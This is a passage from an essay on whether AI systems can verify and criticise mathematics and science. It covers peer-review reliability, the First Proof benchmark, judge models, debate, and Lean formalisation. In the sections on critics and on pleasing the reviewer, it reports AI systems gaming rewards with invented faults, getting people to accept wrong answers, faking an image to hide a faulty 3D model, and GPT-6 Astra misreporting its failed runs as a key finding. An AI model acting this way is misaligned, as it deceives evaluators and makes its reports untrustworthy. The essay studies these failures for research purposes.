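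The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against that conclusion. Nobody has read its 17 million lines, yet mathematicians have good reason to believe it because several kernels accepted it. But De Millo and his colleagues were right that no formal proof can close the specification gap.

A proof assistant can't check whether a definition is sensible. Lean would accept a definition of "polyhedron" that leaves out cubes. Lakatos's objection to monster-barring, which is redefining a term to exclude counterexamples, depended on a judgement about what the concept of a polyhedron is for.

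William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work in geometry, argued in 1994 that mathematicians succeed when their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly". He had learned this from a mistake he made in the 1970s, when he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but published the results without passing on the way of thinking that produced them. Other mathematicians soon began to leave the field because they thought he was about to finish it, though he believed a great deal was left to do.

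Many mathematicians now fear something similar on a larger scale. Soon after OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, 28 Fields medallists published an open letter warning that AI companies could close lines of research early without producing new techniques, questions or understanding (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter.

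In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) turns Thurston's view into a sequence of stages. Someone must solve a problem, verify the solution and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians must then absorb the result and eventually rework it into the subject's standard theory. AI can greatly speed up the first two stages and may improve at the third. But Tao thinks an explanation can be too polished. Human authors tend to apologise for a hard step or treat it with unusual care, which shows readers where to slow down, whereas AI-written proofs often make easy and hard steps look alike.

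Thurston gives the strongest reason for thinking that the judge has to be human. If the aim is for people to understand, a machine can help them but can't understand for them. In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze likewise calls human understanding the goal of mathematical research. Duhem, Longino and Deutsch show at most that science needs judgement, which an AI model might be able to supply. However, Thurston's argument concerns the value of a proof, not its truth. An engineer who only needs to know that a braking system meets its specification can rely on a proof that nobody understands.

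### Copernicus in 1543

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the Earth and the other planets go round the Sun. Astronomers had used Ptolemy's system, with the Earth at the centre, for about 1,400 years. The two systems predicted the planets' positions about equally well, and both could misplace Mars by several degrees. Copernicus's system wasn't clearly simpler either, because he had to add extra small circles, called epicycles, to avoid a device he disliked in Ptolemy's system for varying a planet's speed. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should also appear to shift during the year, but nobody measured this effect, called parallax, until Friedrich Bessel did in 1838.

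Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews scientists on his podcast, argued from this history in 2026 that companies can't easily train AI to make great conceptual discoveries. Training works well in coding and mathematics because each attempt can be checked quickly. One early advantage of Copernicus's theory was that it explained why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. In his system, this happens whenever the Earth overtakes a planet or a planet overtakes the Earth, whereas Ptolemy had to build the effect into his. The theory also implied that Venus has a full set of phases like the Moon's, which Galileo saw in 1610.

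But Tycho Brahe's system had both advantages too. In it, the planets orbit the Sun while the Sun orbits a stationary Earth. Patel says that a naive follower of Popper would have had to wait for parallax to rule out Brahe's system. Astronomers made progress much sooner, so he concludes that they relied on judgement that nobody understands well enough to turn into a procedure.

The history supports only part of this argument. James Bradley found direct evidence of the Earth's motion in the 1720s, more than a century before Bessel, when he discovered that every star's apparent position shifts slightly over the year because the Earth is moving as the starlight arrives. Astronomers already had a lot of indirect evidence before Bradley. Johannes Kepler replaced Copernicus's circles with ellipses, and his tables predicted Mercury's 1631 passage across the Sun to within half a degree, while older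 tables were several degrees out. A supporter of Brahe could have redrawn Kepler's ellipses around a fixed Earth, but Newton's theory of gravity made that very hard to defend in 1687, because the Sun is so much heavier than the Earth.

The experts of the time also mostly judged wrongly. The historian Robert Westman found only ten people who accepted Copernicus's system as physically true between 1543 and 1600. Brahe, the best observer of the age, rejected it for a sensible reason. He could see no parallax, so if Copernicus was right, the stars had to be extremely far away. At that distance, the discs he thought he saw, which were an optical illusion, would have made the stars far bigger than the Sun. Sixteenth-century judgement looks like a success mainly when we count only the few people who turned out to be right.

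We can calculate part of Copernicus's advantage. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn move backwards only around the time they are opposite the Sun in the sky. Copernicus's system requires this, because that is when the Earth overtakes them. Ptolemy's system would have worked equally well if each planet had moved backwards at some other point. If we divide the possible positions relative to the Sun into 12 equal ranges and treat them as equally likely under Ptolemy's system, the chance that all three planets would fall in the range opposite the Sun is 1 in 12³, or 1 in 1,728. By Bayes' theorem, this regularity multiplies the odds of Copernicus's theory against Ptolemy's by 1,728.

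This quantifies what Deutsch means by hard to vary, but the calculation still needs judgement. We chose the 12 ranges, and a supporter of Ptolemy could reply that the link with the Sun had always been part of the theory. Brahe's system also gets the same score as Copernicus's, so Patel is right that astronomers of the 1590s had to choose between those two on other grounds.

Patel himself doubts that anyone can tell in advance which line of research will succeed, and wants many researchers to pursue different ones stubbornly. He cites William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine's atomic weight was about 35.5, and better measurements made the misfit worse. A century later, chemists realised that chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, each with a weight close to a whole number. But astronomers were also stubborn in looking for Vulcan,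 a planet that does not exist. These cases are good evidence for keeping a variety of researchers at work, as Longino would also recommend, but weak evidence for trusting any one expert's verdict.

### How often reviewers agree

If expert judgement tracks the quality of a paper, two experts who read the same paper should usually agree. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. One of their measures was Cohen's kappa,

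κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the share of manuscripts on which two reviewers agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average was 0.17. If each reviewer recommends accepting 30% of manuscripts, chance alone gives 58% agreement, and a kappa of 0.17 raises that only to 65%.

Kappa can make reviewers look worse than they are when one verdict is much more common than the other. If each reviewer rejects only 10% of manuscripts, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.17 means that they agree 85% of the time. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* makes this criticism. It uses a different version of kappa and reports that reviewers for a German medical journal agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection. This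 is a fair objection to some of the low figures, but reviewers who pass nearly everything will often agree even if they can't tell good papers from bad.

Bornmann and colleagues also give an average of 0.34 for a second type of measure, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the manuscripts themselves. Averaging several reviewers helps. If one reviewer's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k reviewers is

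kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.34, six reviewers are needed for a reliability of 0.75, which is commonly considered good. Most journals use two or three. The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, so it doesn't account for mistakes they all share.

In the most direct test, the organisers of the 2014 machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees judge about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions. Of the 166 papers with complete results, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about 43. The committees made 87 acceptances in total, and in 43 of those cases (49%) the other committee rejected the paper. *Arbitrariness of peer review* (2015) gives a figure of 60%. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of submissions that year, so a second committee choosing at random would have rejected about 75% of the papers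 the first accepted.

The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was several times larger. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the duplicated papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would change if the process were run again. The field's growth had not made reviewing noticeably more arbitrary.

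In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence follow up the 2014 papers and estimate that half the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. The scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, but did among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They conclude that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting the best ones, though citations are a crude measure of quality. Despite these findings, the two organisers warn against removing the subjective element from reviewing.

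A much larger study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 grant applications to four Norwegian funders. Average reliability was between 0.50 and 0.65, depending on the funder. Specialists agreed slightly less than general panel members, although the team had predicted the opposite. Persistent differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing a few unusual reviewers wouldn't reduce it much. Some disagreement may be useful, because reviewers who think alike will miss the same faults.

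### How often reviewers catch errors

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so researchers have tested their accuracy by sending them papers containing deliberate mistakes. Fiona Godlee and her colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. In 1998 they reported that the 221 who replied had found two on average, and that 16% had found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports improved the results.

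Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger trial, published in 2008, with 607 of the journal's reviewers. Each of three test papers contained nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, and 2.7 and 3.0 in the later two. After the first paper, the researchers randomly assigned some reviewers to training, which had only a small effect.

If each reviewer independently has a 29% chance of catching a given error, the rate in the first paper, then at least one of three reviewers will catch it 64% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors. But a reviewer doesn't need to find every error to reject a bad paper, so these trials don't directly measure how many bad papers get through. The trials also used medical papers, where readers can't check most of the data for themselves.

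### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein admired the quick decisions of fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the surroundings are regular enough for visible signs to predict what will happen, and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts don't. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right, since people often feel sure in fields where nobody can predict much.

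Journal reviewers rarely find out whether they missed an error, so they can review for decades without getting much better at it. This may be one reason specialists agreed no more than general panel members in the Norwegian data. Feedback about a theory's importance is even slower, and in Copernicus's case it took longer than a lifetime. Mathematicians checking a proof in their own field are much better placed to improve, because the validity of a step doesn't change over time and a colleague can often demonstrate a flaw in a few minutes.

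### First Proof

A project called First Proof let mathematicians apply this kind of expertise to AI-written proofs. On 5 February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They had already answered each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less, and they kept these proofs encrypted until 13 February. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes their tests of the questions on two public systems, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. According to *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026), the systems produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but the experts upheld only those for the ninth and tenth.

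The experts sometimes knew that a proof was wrong before they found the error. The eighth question was whether a surface made of flat pieces could always be smoothed in a certain way. The AI proofs smoothed the surface near each corner and edge, then joined the results. Mohammed Abouzaid saw that there had to be a gap in them, because nothing explained why the choices made in each place would fit together. After careful reading, he found the gap in one proof, which assumed that the regions around the edges and the corners could be kept apart.

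For the seventh question, Shmuel Weinberger refuted a lemma with a simple counterexample, a map that shifts every point of a line by the same distance. He also showed that repairing the lemma would not help. The AI proofs relied on only two properties, and the conclusion is false for known examples that have both, so no proof that uses only those properties can work.

The person who wrote each question judged the answers to it, and might have favoured those that resembled their own. But Joe Kileel upheld a proof that differed from his, and Tamara Kolda thought the AI's method was better than hers, though she found its main idea in an earlier paper that the AI hadn't cited. The experts also explained their objections, so other mathematicians could check them.

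OpenAI's stronger internal model, which had limited human supervision, did better on the same ten problems. OpenAI at first thought that six of the model's proofs were probably correct, but changed its mind about the one for the second problem after reading the organisers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Counting everybody's attempts, AI appears to have solved as many as eight of the ten at least partially, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

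The organisers ran the next two rounds themselves. Each round had new problems and about 30 expert referees, who did not know which system had written which proof. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that in June at least one of four systems passed on seven of the ten problems. The referees often found that a proof worked out routine steps in detail but covered the hardest step with a phrase such as "standard arguments". For one rejected proof, they built a counterexample to a lemma it needed and found that the works cited for the lemma didn't seem to contain it. Abouzaid says in Moskowitz's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that a main finding was how hard the solutions were to check.

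In October the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to First Proof (2026). Wrong answers now scored below zero, so submitting nothing was better than submitting a wrong answer. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and solved three of the other five (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the June and October results, because the problems and the scoring changed. The referees judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

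First Proof is good evidence that specialists can find faults in confident, well-written proofs. It doesn't show how often they accept wrong proofs, because the organisers didn't mix in any they knew to be wrong. A proof assistant could also take over checking each step once somebody had translated the proofs into formal code. The organisers consider producing interesting conjectures or useful definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but they say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it.

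## The case that machines can do the criticism

First Proof needed about 30 expert referees to judge answers to ten problems, and few fields could find that many referees for every AI-written paper. A *judge model*, an AI model used to grade or criticise work, can read a paper for less than a dollar.

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. The Jacobian conjecture fits this view, since its counterexample took 87 years to find but only a few lines of algebra to check. A critic can reject a proof by finding one serious fault, while its author has to get every step right. Models can compare a manuscript with far more literature than a person could read. Researchers can also train and measure a model's criticism by planting errors in papers and counting how many it finds.

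### Grading against a rubric

In the simplest design, a person writes a list of questions about the work, a model answers each one, and a program adds up the answers. Usually nobody trains the model for this task, so the standard comes from whoever wrote the questions. *Into the Unknown* (2026) uses this design for 15 open research problems. An AI agent receives a published paper with its code and data and must write a follow-up. A scientist sets the conditions for success, and a grading agent answers questions about whether the new paper meets them.

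Researchers can compare a judge model's scores with people's, but the comparison may make the judge look more accurate than it is. In *AlphaIdeaBench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.7 Flash score the novelty of 600 machine-learning papers from 1 to 5. Its scores for the novelty of the problem and the method were within one point of the reviewers' on 94% to 97% of papers, but matched exactly on only 43% to 58%. The reviewers' average was close to 3, and a judge that gave every paper a 3 would be within one point of any score from 2 to 4. Gemini 3.7 Flash had also produced the reviewers' scores from their written comments, so the test partly measured the model's consistency with itself.

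### Training a critic

Developers can train a model to find faults if they have examples with known faults. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors insert bugs into code and describe them. Contractors then rated critiques of the code, and the team trained a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques that contractors would rate highly. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer of these false problems than it did alone.

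The Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar problem in 2025 when it trained a critic for DeepSeekMath-V2, a system that writes proofs. Experts scored AI-written proofs, and the critic earned a reward for predicting their scores. It could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right low score but citing faults that did not exist. DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the cited faults were real, and included its verdict in the reward. DeepSeek then used the finished critic's scores to train the model that wrote the proofs. Human judgement came from the experts' scores, but DeepSeek replaced these with repeated automatic verdicts in the last rounds of training.

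### Grading the same work many times

A judge model may give different verdicts on the same proof, so some designs collect several and take a vote. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, query one model 12 times. Five queries use the same general instructions, and the other seven use more specific ones, such as to check each step or look for misused theorems. A proof passes if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are positive. The method requires no further training of the model, but the team used proofs graded by people to choose the instructions and the threshold.

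Voting improved accuracy much less than it would have if the queries' errors were independent. Suppose each query accepts 85% of valid proofs and 30% of flawed ones. With independent errors, the vote would accept 98% of valid proofs and only 0.9% of flawed ones. This would raise *balanced accuracy* (the average of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected) from 77.5% to 98%. For Qwen3.5-35B, a small open-weight model, balanced accuracy on one set of olympiad-level proofs rose only from 75.5% to 85.2%, probably because queries to the same model share many errors.

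Naik and colleagues describe two common ways for a judge model to accept a flawed proof. It may repeat the faulty reasoning and approve it, or it may fill in a missing argument without mentioning that the proof lacked one. They make use of the second error in one of their instructions, which tells the model to repair the proof and to reject the original if the repair was more than trivial.

### Debate before a weaker judge

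Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to settle questions that are too hard for a judge alone. Two copies of a model give different answers and take turns arguing, and the judge, a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. The verdict is the only training signal, and it rewards the winning copy.

Suppose one model defends a hundred-page proof that the judge could not check. Its opponent argues that a particular lemma is false. When the first model defends the lemma, the opponent points to the line where the defence fails, and the judge needs to check only that line. If both debaters argue perfectly, the judge can settle much harder problems this way. In complexity theory, a judge who could verify only written solutions to problems in the class NP could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes deciding who wins from a given position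 in many board games.

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described *obfuscated arguments*, which are so long and complicated that neither debater can find the error, even when one knows that the conclusion is wrong. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that an honest model can win without much more computing power than its opponent, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny errors in the individual steps. This is a mathematical result about idealised debaters, so it doesn't show that trained language models would behave the same way.

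The best-known experiments date from 2024 and used much weaker models. Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue about a story that the judge could not read. Debate raised the share of questions answered correctly from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for model judges. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that the benefit was unreliable when the judge had all the information the debaters had. This case is closer to ordinary reviewing, because a referee usually has the whole paper.

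### Missed errors and false alarms

Judge models used to be poor at telling good work from bad. According to Ding and colleagues, the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found in 2023 that GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct results from flawed ones. By early 2026, Naik and colleagues measured balanced accuracies of 77% to 88% for single judge models on olympiad-level proofs. If the best of these models rejected correct proofs at the same rate as it accepted incorrect ones, and one proof in ten were correct, only 44% of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

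Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested an AI agent on harder material, mostly AI-written answers to First Proof that experts had already judged. The agent divides each proof into steps and tries to rewrite every step in more detail. It lists which facts come from the proof itself, which come from other published work and which are routine. The proof fails if the agent confirms an error or cannot complete a step.

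To test how well a system criticizes scientific papers, researchers mostly plant errors and count how many it finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports a test of an AI checker on published AI papers, in which people also examined each mistake the checker claimed to have found.

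| Test | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, step by step | 0 of 10 flawed proofs | 3 of 11 valid proofs rejected |
| Litvak, best system | 29 of 100 planted errors | Not measured |
| Litvak, all systems pooled | 7 of 100 planted errors | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues, best system | 28% of planted errors | Not measured, but a common complaint from users |
| Nguyen and colleagues, six models pooled | 17% of planted errors | Not measured |
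| *To Err Is Human* | 40% of 90 planted errors | 53 of 316 claimed mistakes (17%) |

Sun's perfect score on flawed proofs comes from only ten proofs, so the actual false acceptance rate could be as high as 26%. When a model judged each proof as a whole, it accepted two of the ten. Both looked rigorous but contained false mathematics that was unfamiliar to the model. The step-by-step agent caught them, but it also rejected valid proofs. One of these relied on writing a certain group as matrices, which specialists would take for granted. The convention was unfamiliar to the agent, which did not assume it. *LemmaBench* (2026) likewise reports that judge models reject proofs for imprecisions that people would find insignificant.

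Stricter instructions don't solve this. Naik and colleagues found that one demanding step-by-step prompt made judge models reject many correct proofs, cutting GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%.

The number of false alarms is unknown in the two largest tests on papers. GPT-5.5, the best system in Litvak's test, made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the comments unrelated to the planted errors were right. *To Err Is Human* reports both how many errors its checker caught and how often it raised false alarms. The checker was usually right when it claimed to have found a mistake, but people considered only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive.

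Pooling different systems helped more than rerunning the same one. Rerunning the general-purpose models three times exposed no new errors in Litvak's test, but all the systems together found 93 of the 100. The seven they all missed were deletions, which are harder to find because nothing left on the page is wrong. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements that the study was preregistered and that it reported every measure. Without them a reader can't rule out selective reporting, but no system flagged this.

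### Preference for a model's own work

A judge model can also favour work for reasons unrelated to its quality. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues showed that language models tended to rate their own summaries above those of other models and of people, even when human readers saw no difference. Models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more strongly. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that some smaller models were so biased towards certain models' proofs, or so inaccurate, that the researchers stopped using them as judges.

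The research group Epoch AI tested six current models on research tasks drawn from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The models preferred their own output to better human work and tended to rely on their first attempts. If a model overrates its own drafts, asking it to criticise and improve them may achieve little.

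*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models in an earlier round of the tests. GPT-6 Astra gave the models too little room to write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone reading only the write-up might have believed that finding.

Using a different model as the judge may not remove the preference. In Future of Being Human's *Publish or Perish*, the academic Andrew Maynard describes editing a paper by Claude Fable 5 line by line to make it more readable. Fable preferred its own version, and so did nearly all the other models he asked. This is one paper, and Maynard may have made it worse. But if the models were wrong, they shared a bias towards a style of writing, and each would have favoured that style whether or not it recognised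 its own work.

### Pleasing the reviewer

These biases become more serious when developers use a judge model to train the system whose work it judges. Suppose the judge scores papers partly for correctness and partly for confident prose. The system can raise its score by improving either one. Once correctness becomes hard to improve further, training will mostly reward confident prose.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated the effect in a simplified setting. They used a large model's scores to stand in for the true quality of an answer, and trained smaller models to imitate those scores. They then optimised a language model to get high scores from one of the smaller models. As they optimised harder, the score from the smaller model kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell.

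People are vulnerable to the same process. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to check the models' answers. The answers were no more correct after training, but people accepted wrong ones more often, by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming problems.

Automated judges can greatly overrate the work of current models. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a benchmark of 240 paid projects. An AI judge gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human evaluators did, although it ranked the models in the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture, but the 3D model was faulty. A judge would have had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice. These results don't show that GPT-5.5 learned to deceive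 a particular judge, since a judge can score work too generously even when the model has had no such training.

### The AI Scientist at ICLR 2025

Human reviewers have also passed a machine-written paper. Yutaro Yamada and colleagues, working with the Japanese company Sakana AI, built the AI Scientist-v2, which proposes an idea, runs the experiments and writes them up. In 2025 they submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference and the workshop's organisers had agreed to the test, and the reviewers knew some submissions might be AI-written but not which ones.

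One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. It reported that a method meant to help neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways had brought no consistent improvement, which suited a workshop that had asked for negative results.

The scores show that the system could write a paper that competent readers found worth discussing. They are weak evidence that its findings were correct, because workshop reviewers rarely rerun experiments. The team found mistakes in the citations and thought that none of the three papers would meet the standard of ICLR's main conference, which typically accepts 20% to 30% of submissions. ICLR workshops typically accept 60% to 70%, so one success in three was below the usual rate. People had also chosen which three papers to submit.

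It is hard to tell from this result whether these reviewers were careless, because they were judging whether a short paper deserved a place at a workshop, and it may have deserved one.

### What would be a fair comparison?

Advocates of judge models reply that human reviewers have biases too. In 2022 Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent the same finance paper to several hundred reviewers. When the only author named was a Nobel laureate, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 65% when it was his little-known co-author. This bias cannot affect a judge model that isn't given the names, but hiding them from human reviewers would help as well.

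The detection rates of Litvak's best system (71% of planted errors) and the *British Medical Journal*'s reviewers (about 29% of major errors) can't be compared directly, because the papers and errors were different and the human reviewers weren't trying to produce 50 comments each. But Litvak's choice of errors worked against the models, because he replaced the first set when it proved too easy for them. A fair test would give people and models the same papers, including some with no planted errors, and have experts judge every criticism without knowing its source. It should also include errors that matter, such as the 713 planted in *FLAWS* (2025), each of which undermines a paper's main claims. A third group, people working with a model, would also be worth testing, since journals could use both.

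Planted errors still can't test whether a critic recognises an important result or a poor research question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to testing this, called a shadow evaluation. Researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work and rejected both attempts. They knew the questions unusually well, as ordinary referees may not, but they also knew that they were grading an AI agent and might have preferred their own approach. Researchers could test judge models in the same way, by comparing the models' verdicts with the original authors', if other experts also graded the work without knowing who had written each paper.

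## Does passing a check show that the theory is right?

Confident prose can't mislead a proof assistant as it can a judge model, but a proof assistant tests only a specification, which may not match what the theory's author meant. Advocates of formal methods think people can catch a mismatch by reading the specification, which is usually short, as it was for the Riemann hypothesis. Critics reply that getting those few lines right is the hard part, because comparing a formal statement with its intended meaning takes judgement.

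### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

The Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians have studied since the 1930s, is whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as its speed, becomes infinite in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of blow-up. It published a paper and a Lean formalisation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours and GPT-6 Astra then formalised it in 17 more.

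In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that the Lean code doesn't confirm the paper. They accept that the code proves the theorem, but they compared parts of it with the paper and found different arguments. They don't claim that the paper is wrong.

One mismatch concerns Lemma 8.6, which starts with a smooth function F on a torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined). It bounds the size of a second function, N⁻¹F, whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F. Let ‖G‖ₘ be the largest size that G or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. The two versions are

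Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K may depend on m but not on F. The paper uses four extra derivatives of F to control N⁻¹F, while the Lean code uses five, so the Lean bound is weaker.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both write F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k made up of two whole numbers. If the first r derivatives of F are bounded, the height of each wave is at most a constant times 1/|k|ʳ. Going from F to N⁻¹F can multiply that height by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by about |k|ᵐ. With r = m + 4, each wave therefore contributes at most about 1/|k|³. In two dimensions such a sum is finite whenever the exponent is above 2, so the paper's bound looks right. The Lean code instead relies on a general result with exponent 4, which requires one more derivative, so Lean did not check the paper's stronger bound.

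The paper and the Lean code also use different inequalities to bound the effect of pressure when comparing two solutions. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the bound in the code also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place.

*OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, and that Hansen thinks the problem is unlikely to be fatal. Anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean code, provided its final statement is right and Lean's kernel has no bug that affects the check. But mathematicians who want to learn from the paper or reuse its lemmas still need to referee it in the usual way.

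### A wrong proof that becomes a right one

Bastounis and colleagues use a simple example to show how a translation can hide an error. The claim is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. Their written proof says that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are at least zero. Both statements are wrong. At x = 0 the product is −1, but p(0) is 1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

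They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. The model returned a proof that compiles, but it uses the correct factorisation, p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). The claim follows because (x − 1)² is never negative and x + 1 is at least zero for the values in question.

A faithful translation would have exposed the mistake, because Lean would have rejected the false factorisation. But when a model keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, the code can depart from the written argument, and if that argument is wrong, the code must depart from it to be accepted.

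A model could translate the Lean proof back into English, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that somebody would have to check that translation too. The translation would also have to match the original paper before anyone could use it to judge whether that paper was right.

### How hard is faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always determine whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial with whole-number coefficients in n and at least nine other unknowns. It defines s as the smallest n for which no natural-number values of the other unknowns make the polynomial zero, sets r = 1/(s + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

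The remark is trivial if r exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no such s, so r doesn't exist and a faithful translator should refuse to continue. Lean may accept a translation anyway. For example, the simpler equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so no s exists. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so the code sets s = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts a statement about a number that the textbook's definition doesn't cover.

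Deciding whether s exists is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem in general. A machine that could solve it would be able to tell whether the equation has a solution for a particular n. But to show that s doesn't exist, the machine would have to find a solution for every n, and there are infinitely many. Bastounis and colleagues extend the argument to more complicated definitions, which lead to even harder problems.

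The theorem rules out a translator that always gives an answer and is never wrong. We can't infer much from it about how often translators fail on ordinary mathematics, where authors usually prove that a number exists before using it. A translator can require that proof and stop if it is missing. Similarly, no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it is provable, yet people and AI models keep proving new theorems. The theorem also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatch, which probably arose because a translation could pass Lean's check without following the paper.

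Meta's attempt to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean is better evidence about practice. In spring 2026 the company announced that it had produced about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI models did most of the checking for faithfulness. For one book, Meta said it had formalised 56% of the target statements. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user whom Bastounis and colleagues quote, could not find one of these statements without a fatal error. Another user found that the successes in algebraic geometry were already in Mathlib. These are informal reviews of parts of the project, but they show that AI judges can miss serious errors in a specification.

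### The Yang–Mills dispute

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists. Physicists already had good reason to trust Yang–Mills theories because their predictions are extremely accurate, but mathematicians wanted proof that the equations define a consistent theory without approximations. The written proof is 1,147 pages long and the Lean version is about a million lines, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The related Millennium Prize problem also requires a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero (a *mass gap*), but OpenAI's proof does not show this.

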